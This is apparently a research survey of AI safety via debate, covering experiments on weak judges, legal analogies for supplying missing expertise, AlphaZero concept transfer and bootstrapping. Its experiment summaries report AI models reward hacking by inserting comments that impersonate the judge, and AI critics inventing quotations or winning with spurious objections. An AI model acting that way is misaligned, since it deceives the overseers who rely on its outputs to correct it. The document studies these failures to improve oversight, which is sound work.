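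The judge also has to know how the smaller claims bear on the larger one. In the forum version of prover-estimator debate, the judge decides whether Bob's estimates for the parts fit his estimate for the whole. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, everyone agrees at the start on a rule for combining the parts, and people have to be able to verify that a breakdown follows it. A judge can easily count papers, but one who doesn't understand displacement can't tell whether a set of claims about ice and air settles what happens to the water.

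The iceberg argument could get past both protocols for this reason. It has two premises and needs both, so its fractional block sensitivity is 2, below a limit of 4. Bob would pick one premise at random. The judge might think of the ice when asked whether the iceberg's displacement increases, and say yes. When asked whether an increase would make the tub overflow, the judge might think of the ice and air together and again say yes. The proofs rule this out by assuming that each claim has one correct answer.

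The protocols could still help a judge get around a concept gap when a claim has many consequences that can be stated in familiar terms. A theory the judge can't follow might make 99 predictions they can check, and be false if most of them failed. A few random checks could then expose a debater who lies about the results. Someone still has to establish that most of the predictions would fail if the theory were false. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. Three temperature readings may look like separate evidence to someone who doesn't know they all came from the same broken thermometer.

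## What debate experiments show about the gap between judge and debaters

Debate theory assumes that the judge decides the last question correctly. Experiments can measure how often real judges do, usually by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues alone and may have to defend the wrong answer. Reported results range from clear gains to losses, and much of the variation seems to depend on which kind of gap researchers put between the judge and the debaters.

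### Hidden stories

In 2023, Michael and colleagues created an information gap by asking judges questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Each debater defended one of two answers in turns of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew those words were in the story. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate.

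Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52 percent of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. More skilful speakers should therefore make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy, possibly because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

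The judges and debaters also had a lot in common, since the same 19 people filled both roles. Twelve came from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. They probably agreed about when a speaker had dodged a question and which side still had something to prove. They also saw the correct answer after each debate, so they could learn together which arguments to trust. The experiment reproduced some of the training that judges and lawyers share, and we can't tell how much the 84 percent result depended on it.

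What debaters know from reading a hidden story is also unusually easy to share with the judge. If they disagree about whether a character lied, the honest debater can quote the sentence that proves the answer. A radiologist who learned to recognise malignant shadows from thousands of scans can't share that knowledge by quoting a sentence.

Two research groups extended this work in 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the story, but used AI debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate helped weaker judges, and helped them more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of it probably came from the debaters finding the right evidence.

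Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

These researchers mostly used models without further training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear success in raising judges' accuracy by training debaters against copies of themselves. The debaters argued about questions from the collection that Michael and colleagues had used.

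### How ability changes the result

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the difference in general ability grows. They had many AI models judge and debate, and gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. The ratings work like those in chess:

> P(judge wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((debater's rating − judge's rating) / 400))

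The judge should win half the time if the ratings are equal, but only 1 time in 11 if the debater's rating is 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected this because even a more capable debater faces an opponent trying to expose it. They saw a similar pattern on two other question sets, but on a fourth, BoolQ, capability made little difference in either role.

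If this pattern continued, a judge's own ability would matter more than how far ahead the debaters were, which would be good for debate. But TruthfulQA largely tests facts. A judge who didn't know whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis would still understand the claim. So the gap between judge and debaters was mainly in information and perhaps partly in skill. We can't infer from the flat line for debaters what would happen if they began using concepts that no available judge had.

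Engels and colleagues also calculated how often oversight would succeed through a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. For a total difference of 400 points in general ability, the best chain based on debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time. This is the chance that every step succeeds, so it isn't comparable with a judge's accuracy on a single question. The chance falls further when the system at the end of the chain is stronger.

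### Answers the judge couldn't have found

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* created a skill gap by having a weaker judge decide whether an answer from a stronger model, the proposer, was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In the debates, a critic as strong as the proposer first said whether it agreed with the answer, and why. In the consultancies, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

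*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports results as plain accuracy, which is easier to interpret than the paper's main measure. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone, and how much more accurate the judge was after debate than after consultancy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
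| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 10.8 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 10.9 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.6 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.3 points (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 0.6 points (could be chance) |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it gained about as much from debate as any judge. It didn't have to find the rule itself, because it could check a critic's claim that the proposed answer was inconsistent with a particular grid. Similarly, a critic of a program could give an input for which the program produced the wrong output. This is good evidence that a judge can sometimes overcome a large skill gap by checking a consequence of the answer in terms it already understands.

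In these experiments, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. These two conditions always occurred together. In the two pairings with no gain, the judges checked much less once there was a critic. They could follow the critic's argument well enough to repeat it, but didn't test it.

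Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on trust. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it correctly identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right but only 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judge's behaviour was rubber-stamping, even though they had told it to verify the solution itself. If so, some of the gain came from deferring to a better-informed party, as a juror might defer to an impressive expert.

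They also added mathematics problems and found gains over consultancy in two of three further pairings. In one of these, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. But it scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution, with nobody arguing for or against it. Debate therefore beat consultancy here because the consultant's arguments lowered the judge's score, while debate left it almost unchanged.

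Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment, objected in the comments that Elasky and colleagues' version wasn't adversarial debate and sounded more like a "scaffolded grader". The critic could agree with a correct answer, so neither side had to defend something it thought false. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version was not adversarial. They also found that further rounds of argument added nothing beyond the critic's opening statement, so their results give little evidence about recursion over many steps.

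### Training against a weaker judge

A skilful debater might learn to exploit its judge during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests this with another skill gap, in mathematics. The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was correct without seeing the true answers.

Without a critic, the model being trained soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained them. The judge approved more and more answers while fewer of them were right. When the researchers also trained a critic, the judge's reliability stayed roughly constant for much longer. The best accuracy the model reached on new problems was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one and 77.3 percent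 when the researchers trained it directly on the true answers.

In early tests with no word limit, the critic overwhelmed the judge with long critiques and won almost every time. The researchers therefore limited it to between 50 and 150 words, which they acknowledge leaves little room to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting the length of its replies, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the problem. Letting the opponent reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

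In another test in the same study, the researchers gave a critic the true answers during training. The critic became good at recognising correct solutions, but when they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. Knowing the answer was evidently not enough to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge was too stubborn or gave feedback too inconsistent to learn from. Perhaps the judge also couldn't follow some of the explanations, but they didn't test this.

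Other attempts have had mixed results. According to the same paper, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, also with a weaker AI judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. So training can improve the answers even while the judge gets worse at telling which are right. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the most successful ones. They found that a critic improved accuracy, but that selecting better critiques added little.

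In both the Gemini study and Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judge and debaters came from the same model family. The Gemini researchers acknowledge that their models had similar designs and training data, and that a gap between people and superhuman AI might cause quite different failures. One reader of Elasky and colleagues' post thought that related models might understand each other better but also share blind spots. These judges are in some ways like a judge who went to the same law school as both advocates. Testing the same debaters with judges from other model families would show how much the shared background helps.

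### Letting the experts change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used questions that come closer to a concept gap. They gave pairs of AI models multiple-choice questions from demanding tests, many at graduate level in subjects such as physics and chemistry, and kept 620 that exactly one of the pair answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were weaker models that got only about 20 percent of these questions right on their own.

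In Jiang and colleagues' debates, each expert had to defend its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, their alternative, the experts tried to find the truth together. Each turn, both identified the crux of their disagreement and decided whether to keep their own answer or adopt the other's. The researchers also tried showing the judge separate arguments from the two experts, who didn't respond to each other.

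| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both experts | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger expert's answer | 64.6% |

One of the two experts was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have been right half the time. On average, the judges did no better than that after five rounds of argument, but the results varied widely. GPT-4o-mini reached 69 percent in one set of debates and only 33 percent in another, which suggests that the wrong expert was often more convincing.

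Disagreement resolution did better than debate, but mostly because the judge rarely had to choose between the experts. The experts reached agreement at least 96 percent of the time, and the judge accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. The advantage disappeared with stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are generally trying to find the truth, and say that both methods are vulnerable if they aren't. But researchers proposed debate for situations where that assumption is unsafe. If two experts agreed on a false answer, these judges would almost certainly accept it.

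Jiang and colleagues measured whether the judges could answer the questions, which doesn't show whether debate failed because the judges lacked concepts or because they lacked skill. The judges may have lacked some concepts, particularly in the hardest questions. But GPT-4o-mini can probably explain most terms in a chemistry textbook and might still lose track of a ten-step calculation, which would be a gap in skill.

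### Lay judges and unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* again uses human judges. The researchers wrote pairs of statements about ten topics in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror images of natural molecules. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research into such flights and later decided they weren't viable.

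Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancies, one copy defended one of the statements and answered the participant's questions. The researchers analysed 507 human decisions across five versions of the experiment, but the main comparison rests on many fewer:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
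|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.2%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |

Debate corrected nearly five times as many people as it misled, a statistically significant improvement. Consultancy misled slightly more people than it corrected, yet it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. The people in consultancy would have been worse supervisors afterwards, because they were more confident in answers that were no better.

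But 57.6 percent is close to chance. Tossing a coin would have given about 46 right answers out of 92, and the debates gave 53. With so few participants, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy could be 50 percent. Accuracy before the debates was below chance, perhaps because the researchers had designed the false statements to be plausible, so part of the improvement only brought it up to chance. Among the 45 people who began with a mistaken view of the general topic, such as that no supersonic aircraft exists, debate raised accuracy from 20 to 44 percent, which is still below chance.

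Combining several judges' answers helped. The researchers put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it.

Although the science was unfamiliar, participants mostly lacked vocabulary or information rather than concepts. The opening question closes a vocabulary gap by explaining that mirror molecules have the same atoms as normal ones in a reversed arrangement. To decide about supersonic flights, a participant only needs to know what a ban is and whether there was one. That is an information gap, as in the experiment with hidden stories, where judges did far better.

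One likely reason is that the readers of the stories could rely on genuine quotations. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, one debater says that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other says that nobody had successfully developed such an aircraft for commercial use. The researchers had told participants not to look anything up, so anyone who hadn't heard of Concorde had to guess which debater was lying. The experiments differ in many other ways, including the judges' experience and the length of the debates, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the quotations. Still, this explanation fits the courts' experience with fabricated citations.

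### Why the AI judges gained less

The researchers also showed the debates to AI judges. The table gives their accuracy when they had no instructions about what to believe beforehand:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
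| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. All the other models in the table still did much better than the people after the debates. Their training data probably included the relevant facts, so debate had little information gap to close. The debates could make them less confident in correct answers, and Gemma-3-4B seems to have been particularly susceptible to this.

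In other tests, the researchers instructed AI judges to start from a correct or mistaken view of the topic. Among the larger models, debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o significantly but did little for the others. When Claude Sonnet 4 started from the mistaken view, debate reduced its accuracy from 13 to 8 percent. This is hard to interpret, because the researchers told the judge both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its mistaken view may just have been following the first instruction.

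The researchers suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not far behind. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Opus 4.5 to benefit, and Gemma-3-4B may have been too weak to evaluate its arguments. But people did benefit, even though they were presumably at the largest disadvantage. The researchers call this tentative because they compared judges that differed in many ways and didn't vary the gap itself.

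### Whether anyone has tested a concept gap

None of these studies isolates a concept gap. To do that, researchers would have to show that a short explanation doesn't close the gap, and then change only whether the judge has the concept. Replacing a weak AI judge with a strong one changes what the judge knows, how well it reasons and how easily a confident speaker sways it.

The physics debates of 2019 and 2020 used a more suitable subject, but the researchers didn't compare judges who knew physics with judges who didn't. Jiang and colleagues used suitable questions but didn't measure which concepts their judges understood.

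Debate has therefore done well mainly where the judge could check something, such as a quotation or the output of a program. These successes support the view that a judge can recognise an answer without being able to produce it. The experiments don't show whether debate works when the decisive claim can't be turned into anything the judge recognises. Debate did poorly on graduate-level questions, but several kinds of gap between judge and debaters could have caused that.

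### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could test this by showing the same debates to judges who had learned the relevant concept and to judges who hadn't. Medical scans would be a suitable subject, because a later biopsy can establish whether a shadow was malignant. The researchers would choose one narrow type of shadow that volunteers could learn to recognise in a few days, and assign the volunteers at random to three groups:

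| Group | Preparation |
|---|---|
| Untaught | A course of the same length on an unrelated subject |
| Definition only | The unrelated course and a one-page explanation of what makes a shadow look malignant |
| Taught | Practice on several hundred scans, with the correct answer after each one |

Before any debate, everyone would classify some new scans without help. If the people with the definition did as well as the taught group, the gap would be only in vocabulary, and the researchers would need a harder concept. If only the taught group did better than chance, the researchers would have created a concept gap.

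Each group would judge a new set of scans. Some people in each group would see only the scan, some would also read a consultancy, and the rest would also read a debate. Every group would read the same recorded consultancies and debates, made for readers with no medical knowledge. The scans would have to be hard enough that even the taught judges often got them wrong alone, so that debate had room to help. None of the judges should have trained with the debaters, because shared habits of argument could affect the result.

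The important comparison is between how much debate improves the accuracy of taught and untaught judges over seeing the scan alone. If it improves both groups equally and leaves the untaught judges reliable, they didn't need the concept. If it helps only the taught judges, debate works only when the judge already has the concept, at least for questions like these. If untaught judges do worse after a debate than with the scan alone, the dishonest debater has probably found a way to exploit what they don't know.

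It would also help to include some debates where the honest debater can point to a consequence in familiar terms, such as a second scan showing that the shadow has grown. Untaught judges might do well in these debates and guess in the others. We would then know that the concept matters only when debaters can't make their case without it, which is roughly what supporters of debate expect.

The experiment would need to be larger than most earlier ones. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 75 percent accuracy, researchers would need about 150 independent judgements in each of the two groups. Testing whether debate helps one group 15 points more than another would take roughly twice as many in each group and condition. Teaching hundreds of people to read scans would be expensive, so a smaller trial could begin with an invented concept, such as a category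 of patterns that takes a few hours to learn. Researchers could also use an invented concept to test AI judges, since they can't have read about it during training.

Judges can't ask questions when they watch recordings. A second version could use live debates and tell the debaters whether the judge had been taught the concept. If untaught judges then did nearly as well as taught ones, the debaters would have explained enough of the concept in the time available, so it would not count as a concept gap for that kind of debate.

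## Ways to supply missing common ground

A judge who lacks a concept could learn it before the hearing. Courts already teach judges about memory chips and the climate, and researchers have taught world chess champions concepts drawn from an AI system. But a judge who knows nothing about a subject can't easily tell a fair introduction from a slanted one, so it matters who teaches.

### Tutorials for judges

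An American patent ends with numbered sentences, called claims, that define the invention. In 1996 the US Supreme Court held that judges, not juries, decide what these claims mean. Before the hearing on that question, many federal judges hold a technology tutorial. If the patent covers a way of correcting errors in memory chips, each side might spend an hour explaining how chips store data and why they sometimes lose it. The judge sets the format and can ask questions, but the lawyers mostly choose what to explain. They are supposed to leave out their arguments about the patent.

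A tutorial without any argument can still help one side. Suppose the patent mentions a "network", and its owner's lawyer casually describes every memory chip as a network of cells. The judge may later find it natural that the patent covers chips. The other side's lawyer also gives a tutorial and can use a different word.

Judge William Alsup of San Francisco used a tutorial in a climate change case in March 2018. San Francisco and Oakland had sued five energy companies, claiming the companies promoted fossil fuels while knowing these caused global warming. According to The Washington Times (2018), Alsup sent both sides eight questions, including what caused the ice ages and why carbon dioxide is a greenhouse gas when oxygen and nitrogen aren't. Each side had two hours to answer, according to EcoWatch's *Chevron Presents on Climate Science While Oil Companies Move to Dismiss* (2018).

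Allen (2018), the climate scientist who spoke first for the cities, called his one-hour introduction to the science an unusual and challenging assignment. Only Chevron's lawyer spoke for the companies. The other four companies disputed the court's jurisdiction, so their lawyers stayed silent. Science Friday's *Climate Science Goes to Court in California Oil Case* reports that Chevron accepted that people are causing global warming but emphasised the uncertainty in projections. The judge therefore heard much the same basic physics from both sides, and could have checked it in a textbook.

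Alsup also controlled much of what he learned. KQED reports that he shaped the presentations through advance questions, interruptions and his own research. But he needed some prior knowledge to do this. He couldn't have asked why carbon dioxide differs from oxygen, for example, if he had never heard of molecules.

We can't tell whether the tutorial improved the judge's decision. In June 2018 he accepted the science but dismissed the case, because he thought a nuisance lawsuit was the wrong way to deal with a global problem. An appeals court later set the dismissal aside in a dispute about jurisdiction. Neither decision depended on what caused the ice ages. In patent cases, judges and lawyers generally like tutorials, but nobody seems to have compared similar cases with and without them.

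### Experts the court appoints

A federal judge can also appoint an expert who works for neither side. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge may ask the parties to nominate people but can choose someone else. The expert must report any findings to both sides, and either side can question the expert under oath before trial and cross-examine them at trial. In most civil cases the parties share the cost, and they can still call their own experts.

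In the 1990s thousands of women claimed that silicone breast implants had made them ill. Judge Sam Pointer, who was handling the federal cases, appointed four scientists from different fields to review the research. In 1998 they reported that the research didn't show that the implants caused the diseases. Their report helped courts that would otherwise have had to keep choosing between the same paid experts.

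Judges rarely appoint their own experts. In Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging's 1993 survey for the Federal Judicial Center, only about one in five federal trial judges had ever appointed one. Judges who had appointed one said that courts almost always decided the disputed issue in line with the expert's view. The experts may have been right, but the judges may also have let them decide the issue, and a judge who needed an expert's help isn't well placed to tell which happened.

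The judge controls which expert teaches, and the parties can challenge what the expert says. But the choice of expert can affect the result, because a toxicologist and an epidemiologist may look at different evidence and trust it to different degrees. An AI appointed as a neutral expert would also face the objection Michael and colleagues made to an AI magistrate, because we would first have to know it was neutral.

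### Experts questioned together

Australian courts developed a procedure called concurrent evidence, also called hot-tubbing. The experts for both sides first meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. They then testify together. The judge takes them through each disagreement, and the experts can answer and question each other before or after the lawyers question them. England added the procedure to its court rules in 2013.

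Suppose two engineers disagree about why the walls of a house have cracked. One says that tree roots dried out the soil. If they testify together, the other can reply at once that this happens in clay, but the house stands on sand. The judge can also ask both whether anyone has tested the soil. If they testified separately, a lawyer might have to consult an engineer to think of that objection, and the judge might hear the two engineers on different days.

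Courts and tribunals in Australia and England have evaluated concurrent evidence mainly by asking participants what they thought of it. Most liked it, and many judges and tribunal members found that it made the experts' opinions easier to compare. These surveys don't show that the decisions were more accurate. Gary Edmond, an Australian law professor, has criticised the enthusiasm for the procedure as greater than the evidence supports.

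The judge directs the discussion, but the experts' joint statement largely determines which points need discussion. If both engineers learned the same mistaken rule about clay, they will list it among the points they agree on. A confident engineer may also talk a better one out of a correct opinion before the judge hears from either of them. The experts in Jiang and colleagues' experiment could mislead a judge in a similar way, since the judge almost always accepted an answer once both experts agreed on it.

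### Judges with technical training

The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and covers 18 European Union countries, supplies some of the missing knowledge by appointing technical experts as judges. A panel in its central division normally has two legally qualified judges and one technically qualified judge, who has a degree and experience in the relevant technology. Local divisions normally start with three legally qualified judges and can add a technical one. Appeal panels normally have three legal judges and two technical ones.

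A chemist on the panel learned chemistry before the dispute and independently of both parties, so the chemist can notice a misleading claim that both sides' lawyers missed, much as a judge can correct two lawyers about the law. The legally trained judges can also ask the chemist basic questions in private without looking foolish.

They may also defer to the chemist on everything difficult. In an ordinary trial, the parties could cross-examine an expert with this much influence, but they aren't present when the judges deliberate. Swiss procedural law partly addresses this problem by requiring courts to disclose their members' special knowledge so that the parties can comment on it. Many of the Unified Patent Court's technical judges work part-time and also practise as patent attorneys, which has led to worries about conflicts of interest.

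The court is too new for there to be much evidence about its decisions. Comparing panels with and without a technical judge wouldn't settle whether the judge helps, because the local divisions are more likely to add one when the technology is hard.

If some people already have the missing concept, AI debate could copy the mixed panel. For example, a panel judging the two radiologists could include a third radiologist. If nobody has the concept, someone first has to extract it from the AI system.

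### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person.

They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help someone solve a task, and looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network produces when it considers a position. They represented each concept as a list of numbers, *v*, and found it by comparing a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one:

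> minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ contains the network's numbers at step *t* of the preferred sequence, and *z*⁻ₜ those for the worse one. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the better plan as in the worse one. For a plan that works by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the total size of the entries in *v*, leaves most of them at zero, so the concept depends on only a few features of the network.

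This method produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that fit only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

1. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. Concepts from these positions probably emerged late in training.
2. They checked whether another AI system could learn the concept. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20 percent of the time. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
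3. They compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games could reproduce the concept. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently did better, which removed another 27.1 percent of those left.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass the last two stages. Success with these concepts is therefore only weak evidence that people could learn the others.

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts, so the grandmasters had to learn them from the examples.

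| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, let a pawn chase it away, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king's protection, so the apparently wasted move let White sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the next four.

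The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did no better on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because that pattern of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The average gain would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although Schut and colleagues made that comparison for the AI student. The grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and call the study a proof of concept.

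Even so, it is some of the best evidence that people can learn from a system that is better than all of them. A supporter of debate could reasonably hope that a few dozen examples would sometimes narrow a concept gap. But the world's best players were probably as well prepared for AlphaZero's ideas as anyone could be, and an ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same solutions.

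AlphaZero also supplied the test's answers, so a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. This is fairly safe in chess, where anyone who doubts a move can play the position out. In a subject with no such check, the same experiment might measure only how much the students had come to agree with their teacher.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters never got a name for what they had learned, and debaters would need one to use the concept in a sentence. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words, both for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines don't quite share.

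They accept that a long enough description in ordinary words might capture any concept. But people couldn't easily combine such descriptions, whereas someone who knows the word "house" can work out what a houseboat is. Familiar words can also mislead. Researchers once found a part of a neural network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". If they had used a new word, everyone would have been reminded that the neuron's response might not match what people mean by sentiment.

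One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, until prompts containing the word produce the right kind of answer. In one test, researchers asked a small model called Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It kept guessing 5 or 7, so after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 percent chance of having found a randomly chosen number. A new word for variety made the guesses much more diverse.

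The researchers used that word to teach the model a human concept, and used a second word to capture one of the model's own. They trained the second word on answers that Gemma had rated highly or poorly, so that it meant roughly "good according to Gemma". When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were extremely "not good". When asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This hints at what Gemma rates poorly, but the experiment didn't test whether people could learn to use the word correctly.

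A judge would also want a definition of a new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and asked Gemma what they meant. They tested each definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. On average, the new words produced 92 percent of the intended change in Gemma's answers, Gemma's longer definitions produced 83 percent, and the best single-word synonym produced 39 percent.

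One of the synonyms Gemma suggested for a new word meaning a single-sentence answer was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from about 43 sentences to 16. The same request reduced the median answer from a Gemini model that had never encountered the new word from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works on machines but, to people, seems unrelated to the new word's meaning.

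Even if neither is lying, two AI debaters could agree on a definition that works for both of them but that a human judge would misunderstand. To find out whether the definition works for the judge, we would have to test the judge, perhaps by asking them to use it to sort new examples.

Most of these words also stood for things that people already understand. One exception was a word for answers that a stronger model would consider more likely, and the smaller model learned to respond to it by training on examples. This is some evidence that a weaker AI system can learn a stronger one's concept, which would be useful if AI systems helped to judge debates.

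### Bootstrapping

Supporters of debate hope to avoid large gaps between judges and debaters by bootstrapping. People first use debate to train a system only slightly more capable than they are. Once they have checked this system, it helps them judge debates between slightly stronger ones, and the process repeats. At each step the judge has only a little more to understand, like a child who already knows multiplication and is learning division.

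Smaller steps also mean more steps, and each one could fail. Suppose developers can reach some level of ability in four steps, each with a 10 percent chance of failure. If the failures are independent, all four steps succeed about 66 percent of the time. Halving the size of the steps gives eight of them. The whole chain then succeeds 85 percent of the time if the chance of failure per step falls to 2 percent, but only 61 percent of the time if it falls to 6 percent. In this example, halving the steps helps only if it reduces the chance of failure per step to about 5 percent or less. The calculation by Engels and colleagues has the same structure, and their best chain of debates crossed a large gap only about half the time.

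Errors can also pass from one step to the next. Suppose the first system overlooks a statistical mistake. It tells the human judge that papers with the mistake are fine, so training rewards the second system for making it. The second system then helps judge the third. By now every judge and debater accepts the mistake, so no debate is likely to expose it. Multiplying the chances of failure at each step doesn't describe this well, because the failures aren't independent.

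Developers could interrupt the chain with checks that don't depend on earlier systems. For example, someone could repeat the experiments in some of the papers at each step. They would have to keep doing this as the experiments became more difficult, since a check that worked on the second system may be too easy for the tenth.

As the chain gets longer, the people at its start may also understand less of what happens at the end. A checked system might explain the next system's concepts to the human judge, or might just say who won. The second option is much faster, but the human judge would then start the debate and receive a result without understanding the arguments.

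### Training the people who judge

Training people to judge would leave more of the decision with them. They could practise on cases with known answers, as medical students practise on old scans, and learn which kinds of argument have fooled them.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats good human input as one of the hardest parts of showing that an AI system is safe. In the sketch, a model that imitates human judges decides the debates. The developer therefore has to show that people's systematic errors are limited and that the model doesn't add many of its own. Random errors matter less, because they should cancel out over many debates.

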